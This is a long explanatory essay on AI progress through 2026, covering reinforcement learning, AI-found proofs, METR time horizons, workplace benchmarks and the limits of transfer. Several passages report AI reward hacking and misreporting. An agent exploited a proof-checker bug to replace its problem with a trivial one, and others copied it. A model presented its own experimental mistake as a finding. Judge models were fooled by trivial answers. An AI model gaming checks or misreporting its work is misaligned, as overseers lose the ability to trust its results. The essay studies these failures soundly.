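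The method fails when no attempt succeeds. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of containing a solution. In all other batches, every attempt gets the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce. Developers can start with easier versions of the problem, give partial credit or run many more attempts, but the model still can't learn to solve a problem that needs an idea it never produces.

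An unreliable checker causes a different failure, because training strengthens whatever passes the check. A model whose code has to pass only three tests may learn to recognise those tests instead of solving the problem. Business strategies and choices of research topic often have no quick test, so the case for progress there depends on whether skills learned on checkable work carry over.

### New ability, or better use of the old?

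In 2025, researchers began debating whether this training creates new abilities or only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. Training seemed to have focused the models on methods they already had and made them less likely to use some rarer ones.

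*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reports a different result after training a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks. The model learned to solve some puzzles that the original version had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original was weak. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a new ability is hard to see in a test on mathematics problems that the model can already half solve.

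Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, came closest to separating the two explanations. Their model first learned several ways of transforming a string of text, one at a time. Reinforcement learning on combinations then gave it a new ability to chain these operations, including in longer chains than it had practised. Training by imitation on the same material did not produce this ability.

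On long problems, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can, in practice, give it a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, it completes the proof 36% of the time.

The theorems that AI proved in 2026 haven't settled whether reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities that a model gained in pretraining. The models that proved them combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and a great deal of computation at the time of use, and we can't tell from a finished proof which of these supplied the idea. But the theorems make the "only sharpening" view much less reassuring to anyone who took it as a reason to expect AI to stay below human level.

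### From contest problems to open ones

Mathematics has unusually reliable ways to check answers, and AI has most clearly surpassed people there. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats that summer as the tipping point, but notes that olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them is weak evidence of research ability.

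The research group Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to be much harder, using original problems with answers that a program can check. When its most difficult part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the test saturated.

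Open problems are a stricter test, because their answers cannot be in the training data. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had found a good arrangement based on a grid and thought that nobody could do much better. The model improved on it by more than he had thought possible, using algebraic number theory, which studies topics such as factorisation in extensions of the whole numbers.

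These tools already existed, though apparently nobody had applied them to this problem. "It just executed like an amazing mathematician," OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture was true. The AI found the solution, and people then tidied up the argument, which experts thought would have been less convincing otherwise. The result fits the idea of combining knowledge that different people hold, on a far larger scale than in Abreu and colleagues' invented world.

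By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had also been found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture is that a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao found this one extremely quick to verify but thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to discover it.

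In August, OpenAI published ten more results. People worked with the same model to turn its arguments into papers. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt. People therefore did little to steer the work beyond choosing the problems, writing the prompts and deciding what to publish.

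*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems, and it got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It solved 63% of those 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation. A mathematician who got results on 9% of the major open problems she tried, in three hours each, would be the greatest in history, but the model still failed on most of the problems.

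AI's most important result in theoretical computer science was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that fixing one fixes the other. Under the conjecture, it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles where hardly any can. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is just as hard. People were doing closely related work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone of their own amid rumours of the AI proof. But Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had studied the conjecture for years, said the AI proof contains a completely new construction. Her assessment is hard to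 reconcile with the view that AI only rearranges what people have written.

Another proof in the same release came closer to rearranging existing ideas. It established the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, although mathematicians had long expected it to require new concepts. Some of its techniques came from two of the number theorists who later worked to understand it, one of whom called the result's implications "staggering."

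Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest in all of mathematics. The ranking is only a rough guide to importance, but 90 successes are hard to explain by AI companies choosing a few problems that suit their models. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples. Still, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a reputation for difficulty can keep experts away from a problem, and that he expected AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard ones.

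### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a convenient choice of example. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which amounts to a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

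Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts the months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of the October results. Alpöge says that he and Claude had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, that he guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. An earlier request to Claude to prove the hypothesis had produced only a by-product, a partial result that Anthropic published. The full proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together, but weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

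Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. One expert who read his short summary told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean version was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof against four criteria:

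- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this without being told to. He still built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof.

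Formal checking gave mathematicians good reason to trust the result before anyone fully understood it. The checking was less complete for the October release, in which 42% of the results came with full Lean certificates. Leech and colleagues note that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, and they regard repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

However, a certificate doesn't explain why a theorem is true, so people who want to use the ideas have to extract them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks. Human-readable accounts are further behind. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to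 thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

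## How AI compares with people across tasks

Researchers have tested AI on software, unfamiliar games, freelance projects and everyday office work as well as mathematics, which gives a better idea of how broad its abilities are than mathematics alone would.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The AI is usually several times faster.

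METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

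ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the AI's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p is 0.8.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

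*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. The commentary forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

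By spring 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 17 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Time horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so the expected slowdown had not arrived.

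The models did much worse when the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of the new tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long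 or too short.

Tenfold increases in the horizon aren't all equally difficult, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The selection of tasks may also make the models look more capable than they are. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, and that most were of kinds AI companies deliberately train on.

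### The same model at 50% and at 99%

The choice of success rate can reverse the verdict on a model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its horizon was about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%. METR's curve also implies a figure for 99%:

1. Going from 12 hours to 70 minutes takes about 3.4 halvings.
2. The left side of the formula equals 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%, which is 3.3 times as much.
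3. So reaching 99% takes about 3.4 × 3.3 ≈ 11 halvings, and 12 hours halved 11 times is about 20 seconds.

Opus 4.6 appears able to take on tasks that involve more than a day's work if a 50% success rate is enough, but it appears to need supervision for anything longer than a web search if the required rate is 99%.

The 20-second figure is a fragile extrapolation. The same calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, gives about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate. A 99% standard may also be unfair to the AI, since the professionals METR hired failed some of the tasks too. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting their failures would raise the AI horizons by 28%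 to 47%.

The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a program can check the result, a 50% success rate may be enough, because five independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, so a model that fails once will often fail again. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI tried the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. The higher threshold is more relevant where nobody can easily check the work, as with much legal or medical advice.

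### Unfamiliar games

Knowledge from training helps models on software tests. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system deals with something new. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

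Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. Both results came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The adaptation preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to the software company MindStudio. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

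The standard setup is better for comparing models, but the adapted one is arguably better for comparing a model with a person, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move. On both setups, AI scores rose from almost zero to most of the human score in eight months.

According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team cautions that a full score does not prove general intelligence. The test compares AI with people who can solve puzzles, not with experts in a profession. The games are also self-contained and have a definite goal, whereas much of the difficulty in a job is deciding what the goal should be.

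### Freelance projects and usable code

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on work that people had been paid to do. They collected 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video production, game development and data analysis, mostly from experienced freelancers. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

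An AI agent receives the original brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time.

In October 2025, evaluators accepted the work of the best agent, Manus, on 2.5% of the projects. About 46% of the submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files, and some had more than one of these faults. The faults could be very basic, such as a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

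Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison, so Fable 5.2 nearly doubled the previous best result.

A pass means the AI equalled the one freelancer who did the project. It doesn't show how the AI compares with a typical freelancer or the best one available. Freelancers also chose which past work to offer, and they probably didn't offer their worst. But evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement, which may not be enough to find a subtle mistake in a building plan. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to clients, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result succeeds. They point out that even an AI with a perfect score might be worse than people at such work.

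Cognition, a company that builds AI programmers, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a software test, on 27 October 2026. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge them. A maintainer may reject code that works but is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

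FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to show a trend. It measures whether a maintainer would approve a change, and maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so Fable's 49.1% can't be used to compare it with a human programmer. The test is still more informative than older ones that were no longer useful. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI concluded one widely used coding test had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

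### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A good professional says "I don't know" when that is the honest answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis checks whether models do so with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

In late October 2026, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm ran some of these models at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is large. If two models each knew the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, the one with a 59% rate would give wrong answers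 to 177 of the other 300, and the one with a 4% rate would give wrong answers to 12.

Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable in current models. But it doesn't disappear as models become more capable, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of the four models and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, and these figures include no human score, so they can't show whether AI is above or below people.

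### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has run the most detailed comparison of AI's work with a single employer's standards. In an earlier trial, AI failed every task that Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to hand over. In a larger test in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the models had to gather context and use tools as employees do.

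*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI models on each task by the percentage of requirements they met. The requirements were those Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the AI's work if an employee had submitted it, and someone would still have to find and fix each mistake. The requirements AI met may also have been the easier ones, so the 65% figure doesn't measure how close AI was to replacing the staff.

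In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round in which people again graded six models by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The two leading models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but they are 17 points apart on real work. This suggests that the index doesn't measure something employers care about. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better than GPT-6 Astra had in October, while Fable gained 17 points from one version to the next.

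The two rounds exposed several kinds of failure:

- **Unoriginal research.** Models reused existing ideas when Epoch wanted new ones.
- **Settling for a first attempt.** They often didn't return to a draft or experiment to improve it.
- **Mistaking a fault for a finding.** GPT-6 Astra gave the models in a pilot experiment too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important discovery about their abilities.
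- **Poor selection.** Models struggled to pick out the main findings. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed a chart with information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.
- **Poor judgement of quality.** Models preferred their own output to better human work.

The last fault makes the others harder to fix, because an agent that can't tell which of two drafts is better will gain little from extra time to revise.

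Epoch's "no task" result excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed before publishing the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The test is also small and covers one research organisation, whose staff know its habits well. It shows where capable models fall short of a demanding employer's standards, but not what share of all jobs they could do.

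### Standing by task

| Standing | Task | Latest result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the best experts | Chess and Go | Programs beat the champions | The best players |
| | Some research mathematics | Proofs of long-open problems | Mathematicians who had tried them |
| Near professionals | Self-contained software tasks | About a work week in length | Skilled contractors new to the task |
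| | Analysing a data centre | Contractor's level | A contractor |
| | Basic charts | Usually acceptable in one try | Epoch's staff |
| Below professionals | Code fit to merge | 49.1% | A maintainer's standard |
| | Freelance projects | 41.3% | The freelancer who did each project |
| | Epoch's other research and design work | 82% of requirements on average, no task passed | Epoch's staff |
| | Designing AI evaluations | None useful | METR's staff |

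ARC-AGI-3 has no row because it compares AI with people in general, and none of these tests covers physical work. The table also combines the best results of different systems. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did poorly in software engineering. No single system has all the strengths in the table, but the table is still a fair picture of what AI can do, because an employer can choose a different model for each job.

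### Closing gaps and messy jobs

People who expect AI to surpass humans across domains point to how fast the gaps are closing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The work-week horizon reported in November is near 40 hours, which she had treated as a high outcome, though it was measured on a newer set of tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart, models also went in six months from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

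On this view, the remaining failures are temporary. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the quality threshold on more tasks as it improves, and people to then hand those tasks over to it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but no longer because of simple errors.

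Sceptics reply that tests are better defined than jobs. METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks suit someone new to a project, whereas an experienced employee draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

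Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference using data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, he finds that the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them directly. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. But these problems would have to be very large to account for the whole gap.

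The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses work that clients had wanted and people graded, rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. This is the best evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. But Epoch's results suggest that higher benchmark scores don't automatically make a model better at a job. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the top of several benchmarks without improving on its predecessor's average in Epoch's work.

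None of these results shows whether the remaining gaps will close, but the Remote Labor Index could soon provide a useful test. The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 to about 1 to 1.4, a 27-fold increase in just over a year. Another increase of that size by the end of 2027 would bring the score to about 95%. A stall at 60% or 70% would instead suggest that AI's abilities will remain uneven across tasks. Even a score of 95% would not show how AI compares with people on the work the index excludes, where success depends on clients, colleagues or results that take months to appear.

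## Whether skill at checkable tasks spreads to open-ended work

Most of the work that AI still does worse than professionals, such as Epoch AI's research tasks, has no automatic test of quality. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to such open-ended work, AI could surpass people broadly by continuing on its present course. If it doesn't, AI could stay far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in most jobs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan already see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task.

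### Why ability follows the scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so developers can train most on tasks that are easily and reliably scored. A program can mark a million algebra solutions overnight, but developers can reliably test a business plan only by running the business.

A task can be easy to check and still be slow for models to learn. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that models were learning to operate ordinary websites more slowly than they learned to code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. His main explanation is that training also requires many attempts from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.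 Developers therefore have to build imitations of common websites and programs, which took a lot of human labour when Patel was writing. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build the imitations itself.

AI companies also pay for new ways to score tasks. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a supplier might hire a specialist in cross-border company buyouts to assemble realistic documents and spreadsheets, set a task and write the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these practice environments from an industry now worth about $10 billion. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that training AI in each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and mentions job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files.

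Models are very capable in areas where someone has paid for good practice, and much less capable in related areas. If practice in mathematics also made a model good at company buyouts, nobody would need to buy practice in buyouts. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used this argument against people who expected human-like learners soon. But law firms also train graduates who already reason well, so the need to buy practice shows that transfer is incomplete without showing how much skill transfers.

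### Patel's exchange with Wu

By November 2026 Patel had become much more optimistic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field. His timetable depends on AI speeding up AI research, but he also makes a separate claim about breadth.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says current models are worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't work as his video editor. He still expects models to improve generally, because GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything and learning methods invented for one task have repeatedly worked on others.

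Cindy Wu objected on X that someone has to define a score before a system can raise it. She wrote that turning vague aims into scores that a system can't cheat is "most of the game of making AGI". Patel answers that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

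His answer works better for learning ability than for particular jobs, because a lower prediction error doesn't show whether a video is well edited. Patel also reports a study he paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. The main data improvements came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But that finding covers pretraining, and Patel himself says that in reinforcement learning experts still write the tasks and the marking criteria, which is the work Wu has in mind.

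### The transformer and reasoning training

Patel's first example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for translation, where it set a record for English to German. Researchers later used transformers to write text, generate images and predict protein shapes.

This is good evidence that a learning method can be general, but the translation model never learned to draw. For each new use, researchers had to collect new data, train a new network and find a measure of success. Finding one was easy for text because the next word in a document provides it. A transformer's success at one task is therefore no evidence that the same trained model will excel at another.

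AlphaZero is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. It used search to master three board games, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a similar search method didn't work well for training a language model. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the developers struggled to train a network to judge half-finished answers.

Patel's second example, reasoning training, is more relevant because one model practises some tasks and then attempts others. Developers first applied it to school mathematics and simple coding problems. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, human judges strongly preferred it to the older GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary language tasks. Later reasoning models became useful in far more fields, but by then developers were also training them directly on many of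 those fields. We therefore can't tell from the improvement of commercial models how much came from transfer.

### Experiments on transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 public models trained for reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement. The copies trained by reinforcement also improved on other kinds of task, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

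The training method therefore matters as well as the training tasks. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts answers the model already tends to give, whereas imitation makes its answers more like someone else's.

Whether skill spreads also depends on the area it would spread to. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) used 92,000 problems from six areas. Models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science when they practised in other areas, but they improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised those tasks directly. Pretraining had covered mathematics, coding and science much more thoroughly, so practice in other areas may mainly have helped the models use what they had already learned.

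All six areas in that study have answers a program can check, as do most of the tasks in the study of Qwen3-14B. Researchers choose such tasks because they are easy to score. The experiments show that skill can spread from one checkable task to another, but they are weak evidence about whether it spreads to open-ended work such as managing a team or choosing a research topic.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three people who train models what technical obstacle would most likely prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, described AI that excels in every test and training environment but never quite copes with the real world. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, agreed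 that this was a danger. He said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but then poor judgement and weak checking of its own work hold it back.

### Scoring work that has no answer key

If skill doesn't spread far enough, developers can try to score open-ended work directly. Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the "evaluation problem". Nobody yet knows how to build measures that give frequent feedback, cover intelligence in general and still work once AI is better than the people who would judge it. Without such measures, training may stall, or it may reward systems for exploiting mistakes in the score.

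AI systems can exploit flaws in scoring even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. They had no power to stop the cheating, but they noticed it, which suggests that AI could help detect such cheating.

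A common way to score open-ended answers is a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a second model marks. For a medical question, one criterion might be whether the answer names the symptoms that need emergency care. The score is then:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over all the criteria

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is that criterion's importance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model scored up to about 30% higher than one trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark.

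So developers can train on more than exact answers. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because HealthBench also uses a model to mark criteria, and its checklist format favors a system trained on checklists. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include, so an essay can meet every criterion and still be dull.

The model that marks the answers is another weak point. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that several widely used models would sometimes mark an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Training a judge on examples of these tricks made it much more resistant, but this covers only known tricks, and a system under training may find others before people do. And if models prefer their own work to better human work, as they did in Epoch AI's tests, a model acting as judge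 could reinforce the habits that need correcting.

Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create new tests, or scoring AI by open-ended results such as scientific progress. Such results are harder to fake than a checklist score, but they are infrequent, so a system learns slowly from them.

### Long tasks and late results

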